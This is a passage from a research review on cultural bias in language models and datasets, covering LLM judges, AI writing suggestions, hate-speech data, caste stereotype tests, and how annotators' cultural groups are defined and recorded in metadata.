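The judges were best at catching straightforward language mistakes and false facts. They were worst at noticing when an answer left out context that a local reader would consider essential. The six strongest judges found only 19% to 31% of these errors. Other errors depended on local associations. One story used jasmine as a pleasant city smell in Indonesia, where readers associate it with funerals and ceremonies. Another sent a character in Bangladesh to a coffee shop when local readers would have expected a roadside tea stall. Giving one judge definitions and examples of such errors raised the share it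 found from 34% to 39%, but also produced more false alarms.

These results don't show that people would do the job well alone. The final dataset has about seven errors per answer, while the human annotators marked an average of 2.26 per answer in the first round. Many entries therefore began as a model's suggestion that people later confirmed. The dataset also doesn't include every error, so some of the judges' apparent false alarms may be real errors. A sensible use of LLM judges would be to suggest errors for local people to check.

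Judges may do better when they are given an expert's answer or criteria. CulturALL's judge is given the correct answer and IndQA's is given the expert's criteria, so neither has to rely entirely on its own cultural knowledge. *JuICE* gives little evidence about this easier task. A judge with criteria could still penalize a good answer that the expert had not anticipated.

Uzor and colleagues compared Gemini 2.0 Flash's grades with their linguist's on 1,238 open-ended answers from other models. Agreement was high on language quality, with a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.83, but below 0.12 on cultural accuracy. The linguist gave nearly every answer the same score for cultural accuracy, which lowers kappa but would not explain why Gemini graded more generously than the linguist on every measure. Relying on Gemini's grades would have made the models appear to know more about Igbo culture than the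 linguist thought they did.

Generous scoring can look like a preference for a particular culture. In *Jury Duty*, Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had five American and five Chinese raters judge 626 AI-generated images of food, fashion and architecture on a five-point scale. Half the images showed American subjects and half showed matching Chinese ones. The questions were about taste, such as whether food from a convenience store looked appealing. Raters within each group largely agreed, but the two groups' average ratings had a correlation of −0.12, though the researchers had deliberately included many items likely to divide the groups.

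Six models, three American and three Chinese, then rated the same images. On average, their ratings differed from the American raters' by 1.37 points and from the Chinese raters' by 1.03. The models were closer to the Chinese raters only on the Chinese images, where they differed from the American raters by 1.83 points and from the Chinese raters by 0.94. On the American images, they were slightly closer to the American raters, differing from them by 0.87 points and from the Chinese raters by 1.10.

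The models' apparent Chinese bias may come from how rarely they gave low ratings. Only 6% to 16% of their ratings were a 1 or a 2, depending on the model. American raters scored American images 2.20 points higher than Chinese ones, while Chinese raters scored Chinese images only 0.85 points higher than American ones. A model that gives almost everything a 3 or a 4 will therefore be closer to the Chinese raters, even if it has no preference for Chinese culture. The models rated American images just 0.16 points higher than Chinese ones.

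The researchers argue that some cultural preference remains after correcting for the models' overly generous ratings. When told to answer as Americans, the models gave more low ratings, but five of the six still leaned towards the Chinese raters on Chinese images. Even the strongest of these instructions produced a low rating in only 22% to 27% of cases where the American raters had given one, so the remaining lean could still be due to generous rating. Showing the models examples of human ratings didn't help, even when the ratings came from Americans. Chinese-made models were slightly closer to the Chinese raters than American-made ones, by about 0.10 points.

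The study shows why a single figure for "agreement with humans" can mislead. On the Chinese images, averaging the two groups would give an error of about 1.4 points and hide that the judges were almost twice as far from one group as from the other. Lee, Sharma and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's agreement with each group separately. The study used ten raters and many deliberately divisive images, so it cannot establish which culture LLM judges favour in general.

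## Studies of the people affected: writing, moderation and stereotypes

Benchmarks test a model by itself, so to find out whether a skewed model harms anyone, researchers have to study the people who write with it, the posts it screens, or the judgements it makes about particular groups. Like the survey comparisons, most of these studies test only finished models, so they show unequal outcomes more often than their causes.

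### Essays written with AI suggestions

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans through Prolific, each of whom had lived in only one country. Each participant wrote four short texts in English: one about a favourite food, one about a favourite public figure, one about a favourite festival or holiday, and one asking a boss for two weeks' leave. A randomly assigned group of 36 Indians and 29 Americans saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o as they typed, and the rest wrote unaided.

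GPT-4o's first suggestion was always pizza or sushi in essays about food and Christmas in essays about festivals. Indians still accepted more of the suggestions they saw than Americans did (25% versus 19%), and accepted text made up a larger share of their essays (53% versus 42% on average).

| | Time per text, unaided | Time per text, with suggestions | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indians | 278 seconds | 180 seconds | 35% |
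| Americans | 232 seconds | 161 seconds | 30% |

The time saved did not differ significantly between Indians and Americans (*p* = 0.34). The researchers base their conclusion that Americans gained more efficiency on a different measure, writing speed divided by the number of suggestions accepted. If two people both write 0.3 words per second, but one accepts three suggestions and the other six, the first scores 0.10 and the second 0.05. Indians accepted more suggestions and wrote more slowly without them, so they would score lower even if the suggestions helped both groups equally.

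There is better evidence that Indian writing became more American. The researchers used software to score how similar pairs of essays were in meaning. The average score for Indian and American essays on the same topic rose from 0.48 without suggestions to 0.54 with them. Any shared source of phrases would make the two groups' essays more alike, so the researchers also compared assisted essays from one country with unaided essays from the other. Suggestions raised the similarity of Indian essays to unaided American ones by 0.22 standard deviations, and of American essays to unaided Indian ones by 0.12. Both effects are small, and the effect on Indian essays may be larger partly because Indians accepted more of the suggested text.

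The suggestions also changed phrasing. A program trained to identify the writer's country was right for 82.9% of the unaided leave requests but only 60% of the assisted ones. Always guessing India would have been right for 55% of the assisted requests.

Changes in what people chose to write about were less clear. Of the 24 Indians who wrote without suggestions, 54% chose an Indian public figure, compared with 44% of the 36 who had them. The share choosing Christmas was 12.5% without suggestions and 13.9% with them. In groups this small, both differences could easily be due to chance.

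Random assignment makes this good evidence that the suggestions changed people's writing, but the study does not show whether GPT-4o's defaults came from its pretraining text or its raters.

In *Fluent but Foreign*, Agarwal and colleagues compared GPT-4o with Sarvam-M, the model for Indian users that leaned towards American opinion in the survey comparisons. Essays written with Sarvam-M had an average similarity of 0.575 to essays Indians wrote without AI, against 0.559 for GPT-4o. Sarvam-M suggested a barbecue to someone writing about Indian Independence Day. When the researchers told it that the user was Indian, its first suggestions were always Indian, but the average similarity rose only to 0.578.

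The unaided and GPT-4o groups are exactly the same size as the Indian groups in the earlier experiment. If they are the same people, the second study extends the first but does not replicate it. The researchers attribute Sarvam-M's behaviour to a shortage of Indian training text. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by varying the training text.

### Email drafts in Japan and the United States

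AI drafts can also move Americans away from their usual style. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) had 86 Japanese and 89 American employees each write three emails to an imagined supervisor in their own language, one unaided, one with a direct AI draft and one with a deferential AI draft. They counted apologies, polite requests and similar markers per 100 words, and calculated the change from each person's unaided email.

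| | Change with direct draft | Change with deferential draft |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | −3.70 | +0.23 |
| Americans | −0.53 | +4.90 |

Sakai and colleagues conclude that a draft influences people more when it clashes with their culture. A simpler explanation is that most people sent the draft with few changes. In every group, at least 87% of the average final email came from the draft. If everyone sends nearly the same text, the people whose usual writing differs most from it will show the largest change, even if they are no more easily influenced than the others.

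The researchers' statistical model supports this explanation. Each additional marker in a person's unaided email reduced the measured change by 0.93, so only 0.07 of that marker carried over to the assisted email. Some of this reduction is probably noise, because one email is a rough measure of a person's style.

The effect is probably smaller in everyday use than in the experiment. The researchers chose the drafts that contrasted most in style and analysed only people who had requested both. This excluded 36% of the Americans but 3% of the Japanese. The models also already adapted somewhat to the user's language, writing more deferentially when prompted in Japanese (10.5 markers per 100 words) than in English (7.8).

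Contrary to expectation, Americans kept about as much of the deferential draft (93.7%) as of the direct one (94.5%). The study traces the change in style to the drafts, not to training data. It did not test whether a Japanese supervisor would mind a blunter email.

Sakai and colleagues also cite *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026), which again found that Indians accepted more AI suggestions than Americans. It found that people relied on the AI less when given a simple overview of its biases.

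### Where hate-speech data comes from

Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *From Languages to Geographies*, surveyed 75 datasets for training hate-speech filters in eight languages and found that the share in English fell from 100% in 2016 to 39% in 2023. For three languages, they also used location tags and profiles to estimate where the Twitter users who wrote the posts lived.

| Language | Over-represented countries include | Under-represented countries include | Share of posts located |
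|---|---|---|---|
| English | United States, United Kingdom | India, Nigeria, Pakistan | 8% |
| Arabic | Jordan | Egypt, Algeria, Iraq | 52% |
| Spanish | Chile, Spain | Colombia, Venezuela, Peru | 27% |

Two of the over-represented countries, Jordan and Chile, are non-Western, and researchers deliberately focused on each when collecting posts. In the English datasets, the skew partly reflects who used Twitter. The makers of these datasets almost never mentioned a country, and none gave the origin of both the posts and the annotators. In one English dataset, 48% of the crowdworkers who labelled the tweets were from Venezuela.

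Tonneau and colleagues argue that people in under-represented countries face more moderation errors. A filter may miss attacks on the Fulani, an ethnic group often targeted in Nigeria but not in the United States. It may also remove harmless Ecuadorean posts containing "fregar", a word that can sound misogynistic in Spain. Skewed training data could plausibly cause such harm, but the study counted where posts came from and did not measure how often filters misclassified them.

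Researchers need data with a realistic share of hateful posts to measure those errors, but most hate-speech datasets contain far more hate than an ordinary feed. Suppose a filter catches 90% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If half of all posts are hateful, about 95% of the posts it flags will be hateful. If only 1% are hateful, that figure drops to about 15%, so most flagged posts will be harmless.

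*HateDay* (2024) provides a more suitable sample of 240,000 annotated tweets from a single day in September 2022. It has 20,000 tweets chosen at random for each of eight languages and for each of four countries (India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States). But if 1% of tweets were hateful, each country would have only about 200 hateful examples, too few to detect small differences in how often a filter misses them.

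### Reclaimed slurs

Some members of targeted groups use a slur among themselves as a sign of solidarity, and moderation software often flags these posts as abuse. One proposed remedy is to have members of the group label the data. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) tested how much such annotators agree. They recruited 21 people through organizations for Black, LGBTQIA+ and women AI researchers. Each person worked on a slur that their own community had reclaimed, either the n-word, the f-word (an anti-gay slur) or the b-word, and there were 100 posts to label for each slur.

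Krippendorff's alpha was 0.06 for the n-word, 0.15 for the f-word and 0.21 for the b-word, about as low as the agreement within world regions in D3CODE. Assuming a particular kind of author barely improved agreement. On whether to report a post as hate speech, alpha was 0.18 when annotators assumed that the author belonged to the community and 0.15 when they assumed an outsider.

Scores from Perspective, Google's toxicity tool, matched the annotators' decisions poorly. For the n-word and the f-word, the scores were closer to the decisions annotators made when they assumed an outsider had written the post. The study doesn't show that Perspective's training labels caused this. Missing context could also be the cause, since the text of a post often doesn't reveal who wrote it, and better labels would not add that information.

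These results are weak evidence about the wider communities because there were so few annotators, all recruited through AI organizations. They do give reason to doubt that hiring people from an affected group will produce one correct label. The communities were defined by American slurs, but Nigerian annotators could disagree about Nigerian posts for similar reasons.

### Caste and other Indian categories

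Well-known tests for stereotypes use American social categories and leave out caste, the hereditary system that ranks Brahmins highest and Dalits, once called "untouchables", lowest. *Inspect India Evals* (2026) contains BharatBBQ, an Indian test whose 13 categories include caste, tribal community and linguistic group.

In *INDIAN-BHED*, Khandelwal, Tonneau and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison of Indian and American stereotypes in language models. They wrote 229 pairs of English sentences about caste and religion in India. One sentence in each pair expressed a stereotype, and the other named a different group, such as "Buddhist" instead of "Muslim". They took American pairs about race and gender from an existing dataset. The score is the percentage of pairs for which a model preferred the stereotype, so 50 means no overall preference.

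| | Caste | Religion, India | Gender, US | Race, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 79.5 | 70.5 | 50.9 | 61.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 56.6 | 72.4 | 68.6 | 63.5 |
| Average of ten models | 61.2 | 65.8 | 58.7 | 54.8 |

The researchers describe bias as consistently stronger in the Indian context, but four of the ten models scored lower on caste than on either American category. With only 106 caste pairs, a perfectly balanced model would usually score between about 40 and 60 by chance, and five of the models scored within that range.

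The two sets of sentences also differ in quality. Three professors reviewed the Indian pairs, while crowdworkers wrote most of the American ones, many of which the researchers had to discard. Some of the difference in scores may therefore come from the quality of the sentences. Khandelwal and colleagues say they cannot determine whether the difference is caused by training text, weaker efforts to remove Indian biases, or something else.

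These models are now old. Vedula, Anghan and colleagues (2026), in *ImplicitBBQ*, tested 11 newer ones with questions that gave too little information to answer, so the correct response was "unknown". Some questions named a person's group, while others only hinted at it, for example by mentioning the sacred thread that Brahmins wear. The researchers calculated

bias = (1 − *u*)(2*s* − 1),

where *u* is the share of "unknown" answers and *s* is the share of the remaining answers that fit the stereotype. A model that answers "unknown" 20% of the time and follows the stereotype in 87.5% of its other answers would score 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60.

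| | Bias when group is named | Bias when group is hinted at |
|---|---|---|
| Eight open-weight models, average | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.12 | 0.09 |

Hints greatly increased bias in the open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, but not in Gemini or GPT-5-mini. Caste was the worst category for the open-weight models, with an average bias score of 0.60 when it was hinted at. Claude scored 0.23 on caste and Gemini 0.15, though the researchers tested the three closed models on only 600 questions across all categories and settings.

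When the researchers replaced the hints with neutral details, such as a blue pen, the open-weight models answered correctly at least 93% of the time. The hints therefore caused the stereotyped answers, but the experiment can't show how the models learned the associations. Some open-weight models were also biased when the question named the caste, with Llama 3.1 8B scoring 0.48. Safety training may have covered American categories and neglected caste, but the study did not examine training.

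The results also do not divide neatly into well-studied and neglected categories. Vedula and colleagues call gender the least affected category, but if all six categories count equally, their averages imply a gender score of roughly 0.25, higher than the scores for region (0.15) and religion (0.11).

Caste also affects models' judgements in more realistic tasks. Naik, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Sima AIunty*, took real profiles from an Indian matchmaking site and varied the caste and income. They asked five families of models, including the Indian BharatGPT, to rate matches from the viewpoint of a bride or groom of a stated caste. On average, the models rated same-caste matches up to about 30% higher than others. Ratings were lower the further apart the two castes were, with an additional penalty for Dalits.

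The models rated social acceptance, marital stability and cultural compatibility. In a 2012 survey, only about 5% of Indian marriages crossed caste lines, so a model that accurately predicted other people's disapproval would also give cross-caste matches lower ratings. The ratings would still do harm if a matchmaking service used them to choose whom to recommend. The study shows that the ratings are unequal, but it does not separate prejudice learned in training from an accurate description of prejudice in society.

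Which Indian categories show the most bias depends on the test. *IndiCASA* (2025) found relatively low bias on religion, the category with the highest average in the study by Khandelwal and colleagues. It also found no consistent difference between caste and socioeconomic status. Several tests have found some caste bias, and *AMBEDKAR* (2025) reports that GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 favoured dominant castes.

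The language of the test can also affect the results. *AmchiBias* (2026) tested five models on stereotypes about groups in Goa, a state in western India. In English, all five preferred caste stereotypes more than half the time, though the result was statistically significant for only three. In Konkani, the local language, the rate fell to 51.5% in one model built for Indian languages and to 43.6% and 44.6% in two others.

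A score near 50% in Konkani may reflect a model's poor grasp of the language rather than greater fairness. Konkani speakers use local caste names, such as "Bamon" for Brahmin, and a model that doesn't recognize the name cannot apply the stereotype. Two of the five models could barely process Konkani. *Lost in Translation* (2026), which includes new test items on caste, tribe and labour migration, warns that its scores do not show whether any model is fair or unfair in a given language.

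## How cultural groups are defined and recorded as metadata

These studies used different criteria to decide who counted as Indian, Nigerian or American. Some went by where people lived, some by where they were born and some by the language they spoke. The choice determines who ends up in a dataset and what later users can learn from it.

### Proxies for culture

Researchers can't measure culture directly, so they record a stand-in called a **cultural proxy**. Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs*, reviewed 90 papers and found that none explicitly defined culture, so in practice each paper's choice of data served as its definition.

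The review divides proxies for culture into two kinds. Demographic proxies identify a group of people, for example by region, language, religion or ethnicity. Semantic proxies identify a part of life, such as food or values. Most studies need both. A test about festivals in Indonesia uses Indonesia as its demographic proxy and festivals as its semantic one.

The semantic proxies covered little of daily life. Adilazuarda and colleagues borrowed a list of 21 areas of meaning that vary between cultures, and the papers covered only four: emotions and values, food and drink, social and political relations, and basic actions and technology. Some papers also used personal names, which are not on the list. No paper covered kinship, clothing or the house, so a model could have done well on all these tests without knowing, for example, Indonesian kinship terms.

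Of the 90 papers, 37 used region as a demographic proxy, 35 used language and 17 used both. In total, 89 papers used at least one of the two if these groups are separate, or 55 if the 17 are also counted in the first two figures.

*CULTUREMINE* (Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 378 papers and found a much larger lead for language, which was the main proxy in 72.8% of them, compared with 22.2% for a country or region and 5% for anything else. This is weak evidence that the field has moved towards language, because the newer survey gave each paper one main proxy and so had to count a Korean-language dataset about Korea under either language or country. It also includes work on translation, where language is the obvious choice.

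Papers that use language or country and region as a proxy for culture concentrate on a few groups. Chakraborty and colleagues found that, among papers covering ten groups or fewer, over half of those using language included English, and 104 of the 113 languages appeared in fewer than 20 papers each. Of the 79 countries and regions, 70 appeared five times or fewer.

### The case against national cultures

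Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025) argue in *Culture is Not Trivia* that these proxies rest on a mistaken idea of what culture is. They read the limitations sections of 57 papers, 36% of which used nationality as a proxy. In about 37% of the papers, researchers criticized their own proxy as too narrow or too coarse, and in 12% they acknowledged that their data could not keep up with a changing culture. Zhou and colleagues think researchers keep reporting the same faults because they lack a theory of culture.

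The proposed theory comes from sociocultural linguistics, which holds that people create identities through interaction rather than simply having them. One person belongs to national, regional, professional and local groups at once, and different memberships matter in different situations. In one example, two Latina students from rival gangs argue at an American high school. One speaks Spanish, partly to assert that she is Mexican, and the other replies that her Spanish isn't good enough. Labeling both speakers "Mexican" would hide this dispute over identity.

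Zhou and colleagues then apply the theory to datasets that mine the web for cultural facts, such as the claim that people in the American Midwest call fizzy drinks "pop". A Midwesterner ordering a pop is evidence of how Midwesterners speak, while someone writing that Midwesterners say "pop" is evidence of what people believe about them. Mined facts are mostly of the second kind, so the researchers conclude that these datasets can only capture stereotypes, in a technical sense of the word that includes beliefs that may be accurate and useful. But the method will miss any custom that nobody thinks is worth mentioning.

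Useful metadata has to record where a text comes from separately from whom it describes. Otherwise, a British visitor's post about a Nigerian wedding and an invitation written by a family in Lagos could both be tagged "Nigeria", even though they are evidence of different things.

The argument applies less strongly to country labels used for audits. Adilazuarda and colleagues concede that comparing a region with "the West" is sociologically problematic, because the West also contains many cultures, but they still consider the comparison useful in practice for showing how poorly models represent non-Western practices. An audit also requires fewer assumptions than a description of a culture. For example, a researcher can check addresses to find that none of a dataset's 500 annotators live in Nigeria, without assuming that Nigerians share a culture.

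The same label cannot show that a dataset represents Nigeria well, since 50 Nigerian annotators might all be graduates living in Lagos. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (2025) criticizes many benchmarks for letting a few annotators stand for a whole group, which removes differences of class, gender, generation and religion. It also notes that the SEAExam benchmark puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under a single label. That label is too coarse even for an audit, because nobody could tell from it whether Thailand was missing.

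Zhou and colleagues recommend localization, which means adapting a system to a specific use and audience, rather than modelling whole cultures. They suggest that for a healthcare chatbot, differences in medical literacy may matter more than nationality. This is sensible advice for someone building a product, but the makers of a general dataset don't know who will use it, so they need to record enough detail for later users to define their own groups.

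### Who counts as a member

Existing datasets use at least six rules to decide who belongs to a cultural group. Santy and colleagues asked volunteers to relabel social situations and hate speech, and grouped the volunteers both by the country where they lived and by the country where they had lived longest. *WorldBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that work with documents and spreadsheets, used country of birth together with residence. *JuICE* required annotators to have spent at least half their lives in the target country and to be proficient in English and the local language.

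For the image ratings in *Jury Duty*, Lee and colleagues recruited people who identified with the culture and ethnic group, spent at least ten hours a week on the country's social media and spoke the language fluently. For CulturALL, Lin and colleagues accepted native speakers, along with near-native speakers who had lived and studied in the language community for more than five consecutive years.

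Suppose an annotator named Tola, aged 28, was born in Lagos, moved to London at ten and has lived there since. She is a native speaker of Yoruba and English, spends 12 hours a week on Nigerian social media and 12 on British, and considers herself both Yoruba and British.

| Rule | Does she count for Nigeria? | Does she count for Britain? |
|---|---|---|
| Lives there now | No | Yes |
| Has lived there longest | No | Yes |
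| Was born there | Yes | No |
| Has spent at least half her life there | No | Yes |
| Identifies with it and follows its social media | Yes | Yes |
| Speaks or has studied the language | Yes, through Yoruba | Yes, through English |

Some of these answers depend on small details. Under the half-a-life rule, Tola was Nigerian at 19, both Nigerian and British on her twentieth birthday, and only British after that. Someone who had spent a third of their life in each of three countries would belong to none of them.

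The language rule does not identify a country. A man from Leeds who studied Yoruba to a near-native level and lived in Lagos for six years could also write the Nigerian questions. Lin and colleagues also seem to have applied the rule loosely, because the profiles of some near-native volunteers mention too little residence or none.

Datasets that combine several criteria for annotators can exclude Tola altogether. *WorldBench* required its annotators to have been born in the target country and to live there, so she could not work on either country's tasks. *VideoNorms* (2025), a dataset about social norms in American and Chinese shows, checked annotators' country of residence, main language and earliest language, and required them to identify as monocultural. Tola would not qualify because she identifies with two cultures.

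Strict rules make sense when researchers want people who know one set of norms very well. But they can also make two countries look more different than they are, because they exclude the people most likely to fall between them. A comparison of "monocultural" Nigerians and Britons would show how those two groups differ, but a filter for British users would also have to work for people like Tola.

The best rule for assigning annotators to a cultural group depends on the task. Current residence suits a dataset for moderating comments in Britain. Childhood residence would be a better guide for questions about playground games in Lagos, because someone who grew up there may know more than someone who moved there at 30. Media use could matter more for recent slang. Researchers can get country of birth and residence from some recruitment platforms, but they usually have to rely on annotators to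 report their own identity and media habits.

### How consistently people label culture

Assigning a cultural label to a text is harder than assigning one to an annotator. For the Culture Funnel, Sahu and colleagues had three people check a sample of the tags in six languages, with simplified and traditional Chinese checked separately. Agreement on the culture tag, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, ranged from 0.24 in French to 0.57 in Korean. Agreement on place ranged from 0.47 in Korean to 0.94 in traditional Chinese.

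These figures do not show how much people agree on whose culture a text describes. The culture tag's seven values distinguish types of culture such as traditions, shared attitudes, behaviour in a particular situation, and stereotypes. Two people could agree that a question about wedding gifts in Egypt was cultural but disagree about whether it concerned a tradition or behaviour. The check on place had only two possible values, so it was probably easier than choosing among all the world's countries. Place seems easier to label than type of culture, but the size of the gap in agreement means little.

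In the FineWeb-CLaR audit, Al Ghussin and colleagues gave two annotators ten documents and a list of keywords for each of 100 topics. The annotators had to choose the best of 14 cultural categories, or none, and their agreement gave a Cohen's kappa of 0.25. The statistic is

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

If the annotators had used all 15 options equally often, they would have agreed on 6.7% of topics by chance, and a kappa of 0.25 would mean they chose the same option for 30%. They could not settle on a category for 15 of the 100 topics. The instructions probably caused some of this disagreement because they allowed only one category per topic, and a topic about wedding food, for example, may fit two equally well.

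Labels this uncertain can still support broad comparisons. For example, a hypothetical tagger might detect 80% of cultural texts and wrongly flag 5% of the others.

| True cultural share | Share the tagger reports |
|---|---|
| 60% | 50% |
| 10% | 12.5% |
| 1% | 5.75% |

The tagger shrinks the difference between the first two datasets from 50 points to 37.5, but they remain easy to tell apart. Its figure for the third dataset is nearly six times too high. A poor tagger can therefore still reveal large differences, but its estimates of rare content may consist mostly of errors, as with the hate-speech filter in the previous section.

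This reasoning assumes that the tagger makes errors at the same rate in every dataset. In the Culture Funnel, agreement between the model and the majority of annotators ranged from 0.11 in traditional Chinese to 0.61 in Hindi. Comparing two Hindi datasets is therefore safer than comparing a Hindi dataset with a Chinese one.

Labelling errors also make rankings less reliable. Al Ghussin and colleagues randomly reassigned their topics 1,000 times at the measured error rate. Their counts of which regions and categories had text held up every time, but the exact order of region pairs, from most to least different, was only partly preserved. Labels of this quality are not reliable enough to rank categories that are close together or to be trusted for any single text.

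### Documentation schemes

Dataset makers have several standard forms for recording details about cultural groups. Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed one of these, the data statement, for language data in 2018. A data statement explains why the makers chose the texts and which variety of the language they contain. It describes the speakers and the annotators separately, along with the time, place and intended audience of the original speech or writing.

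The same year, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets of every kind. In a datasheet, the makers of a dataset answer questions about why they created it, what it contains, how they collected and labelled it, what people should use it for, and who maintains it. CrowdWorkSheets, which Mark Díaz and colleagues introduced in 2022, concentrates on annotation. Its questions cover how the requester framed the task and chose the platform and pay, whose perspectives the labels should include, and what happened when annotators disagreed.

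Data statements come closest to what a cultural audit needs because they describe speakers and annotators separately. CrowdWorkSheets also covers the instructions given to annotators, which matter when a requester in one country sets the standard for workers in another. But all three formats rely mainly on written answers, which are useful for learning about one dataset but hard to use for counting countries across thousands. Sahu and colleagues add that data cards, another common format for summarizing a dataset, usually lack tags for culture and place.

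*The GaoYao Benchmark* (2026) includes a data card that gives a good written account of its annotators. They were full-time employees of a language services company, and they had native proficiency and experience in work such as translation or editing. They answered questions about everyday life from their own experience, without AI or search engines, and marked a question "not applicable" if their culture had no clear consensus. Reviewers challenged doubtful answers, and the annotators then had to change or defend them.

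The "not applicable" option prevents some false precision, since annotators don't have to invent a national custom. Each answer still depends on one annotator's view of what other people do. An annotator from Lagos may sincerely report a consensus that people in Kano would dispute.

### A sample record

Metadata should also be worded carefully when it describes where a text comes from. Koch, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) collected 9,600 YouTube comments for *GENDIS* to study how people in India, Kenya and Nigeria write about gender. They used the 5,000 most popular channels listed under each country by Social Blade, an analytics company. A listing does not confirm the nationality of the channel's owner, let alone that of the commenters. Between 6% and 12% of the comments for each country were in languages not on the researchers' list for that country. Metadata should therefore describe the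 Nigerian portion as "comments on channels listed under Nigeria" rather than "Nigerian comments", which assumes the commenters' nationality.

The following record is for an invented dataset of 5,000 comments about weddings, labelled by 60 people.

| Field | Entry | Evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text origin | Channels listed under Nigeria | Analytics company | High for channels, low for commenters |
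| People described | Nigerians, 3,900 comments; Britons, 700; unclear, 800 | Two readers per comment | Medium |
| Annotators' current residence | Nigeria, 48; UK, 12 | Recruitment platform | Medium |
| Annotators' residence before age 18 | Nigeria, 55; UK, 9 | Questionnaire | Medium |
| Annotators' languages | English, 60; Nigerian Pidgin, 51; Yoruba, 38; Igbo, 11 | Questionnaire and short test | High |
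| Groups annotators named | Yoruba, 36; British, 13; Igbo, 10; no answer, 5 | Optional open question | High, as self-description |
| Author of instructions | Team in Leeds, revised in Lagos | Project files | High |
| Producer countries | Nigeria and UK | Authors' affiliations | High |

High confidence here means that the makers observed something directly or checked it against a second source. Medium means that they relied on one statement or judgement, and low means that they inferred it, as when an auditor infers a region from a web address. AtlasNLP similarly distinguishes explicit from inferred countries. Each field needs its own rating, because makers can be certain where they work but have little idea where their commenters live.

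Several rows add up to more than the total because the record lets a person or comment count towards more than one group. Four annotators lived in both countries as children, and 400 comments describe both Nigerians and Britons. Tola would count towards the UK for current residence, towards both countries for childhood, and towards both "Yoruba" and "British" in the groups people named. Later users could include her whether they needed British residents or Yoruba speakers. The half-a-life rule would require the number of years she had spent in each country, which the makers could keep in a restricted file.

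Annotators' languages should have their own row in the metadata because a country label can hide the fact that a panel doesn't know some of the languages in the data. The three Nigerian annotators for GENDIS reported speaking English, Hausa and Yoruba, but about 7% of the Nigerian comments contained Igbo and 18% contained Nigerian Pidgin. Agreement on whether a comment referred to gender (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.54 in Nigeria, compared with 0.80 in India and 0.79 in Kenya.

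Nigeria also accounted for 306 of the 362 comments that most annotators considered gender-related but where no majority agreed on whether the reference was negative, positive or neutral. Annotators disagreed about the Igbo phrase "nwanyi oma", meaning "good woman", but also about English phrases such as "man must hustle", so missing language skills cannot explain all the disagreement. A record that listed only "three Nigerian annotators" would give readers no reason to consider that missing language skills might explain some of it.

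### Privacy, stereotypes and missing categories

Recording more about annotators makes them easier to identify. Koch and colleagues had only three annotators per country, so they reported traits by team rather than by person. This offers limited protection in such small groups. Their paper gives each team's age bands, genders and fields of study or work, and every team had exactly one man. The researchers recruited through professional networks, so a colleague might well recognize an annotator. They also released the individual labels, from which that colleague could learn how the annotator judged comments about women or transgender people.

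The background questions were voluntary, and eight of the nine annotators answered them. The researchers filled in the ninth annotator's characteristics from their own knowledge. Unless that annotator agreed, this undermines their choice not to answer.

Annotators in larger panels can still be identifiable if the record combines several traits. Twenty countries, two genders, four age bands and five religions give 800 possible combinations. If 300 annotators were each equally likely to have any of these combinations, about 69% would be the only person with theirs. The sample record avoids this by counting each trait separately, and could leave out any group with fewer than five members. As a result, readers cannot find out, for example, how many of the Yoruba speakers live in London.

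Some traits are too dangerous to publish, even as counts. Recording sexual orientation could expose annotators to prosecution in a country where same-sex relations are a crime, and recording religion or political affiliation can carry similar risks elsewhere. Dataset makers can't easily predict who will obtain the file in ten years, so the safest course is to collect such traits only when the research question requires them.

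Stereotyping is a different risk, because it can harm people who never worked on the dataset. Chakraborty and colleagues warn that proxies can make a culture seem fixed and uniform. A developer might take the majority answer from 36 Yoruba annotators, call it "the Yoruba view" and train a model to give it to every Yoruba user. Publishing the full spread of answers, with the date and the number of annotators, makes this mistake harder to make by accident, but it won't stop a developer who wants a single answer.

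Leaving out group labels also causes problems, particularly when the standard list comes from elsewhere. Adilazuarda and colleagues observe that Western discussions of diversity have strongly influenced which demographic proxies researchers study, so categories such as caste get overlooked. If a form records Indian annotators' race and gender but not their caste, researchers cannot use it to check whether a panel includes any Dalits. The GENDIS guidelines did include caste, and annotators were to count an attack as negative if it combined caste with gender. Annotators can label caste in a text this way without disclosing their own.

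An optional open question lets people name categories that the researchers had not considered, but some Dalit annotators may prefer not to answer it. The data would then look the same as if the panel had no Dalit annotators. In a small panel, the researchers could ask members privately whether they would agree to a published statement that the panel included Dalit annotators, without saying how many. Readers would learn less than from a full table, but the annotators would keep some control over what others could find out about them.

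## Trials of dataset design: what reduces the skew

Dataset makers who have recorded their annotators' backgrounds can correct an unbalanced pool by recruiting more people from under-represented groups or by giving more weight to the answers they already have from those groups. Weighting costs less, but it makes the result depend on fewer people.

### Quotas and weights

A quota sets how many people to recruit from each group, while a weight corrects the balance after recruitment. The weight equals a group's share of the population divided by its share of the pool. Suppose a pool has 80 Western and 20 non-Western annotators, and the population is 12% Western. Each Western answer gets a weight of 0.12 ÷ 0.80 = 0.15, and each non-Western answer gets 0.88 ÷ 0.20 = 4.4, so one non-Western answer counts as much as about 29 Western ones.

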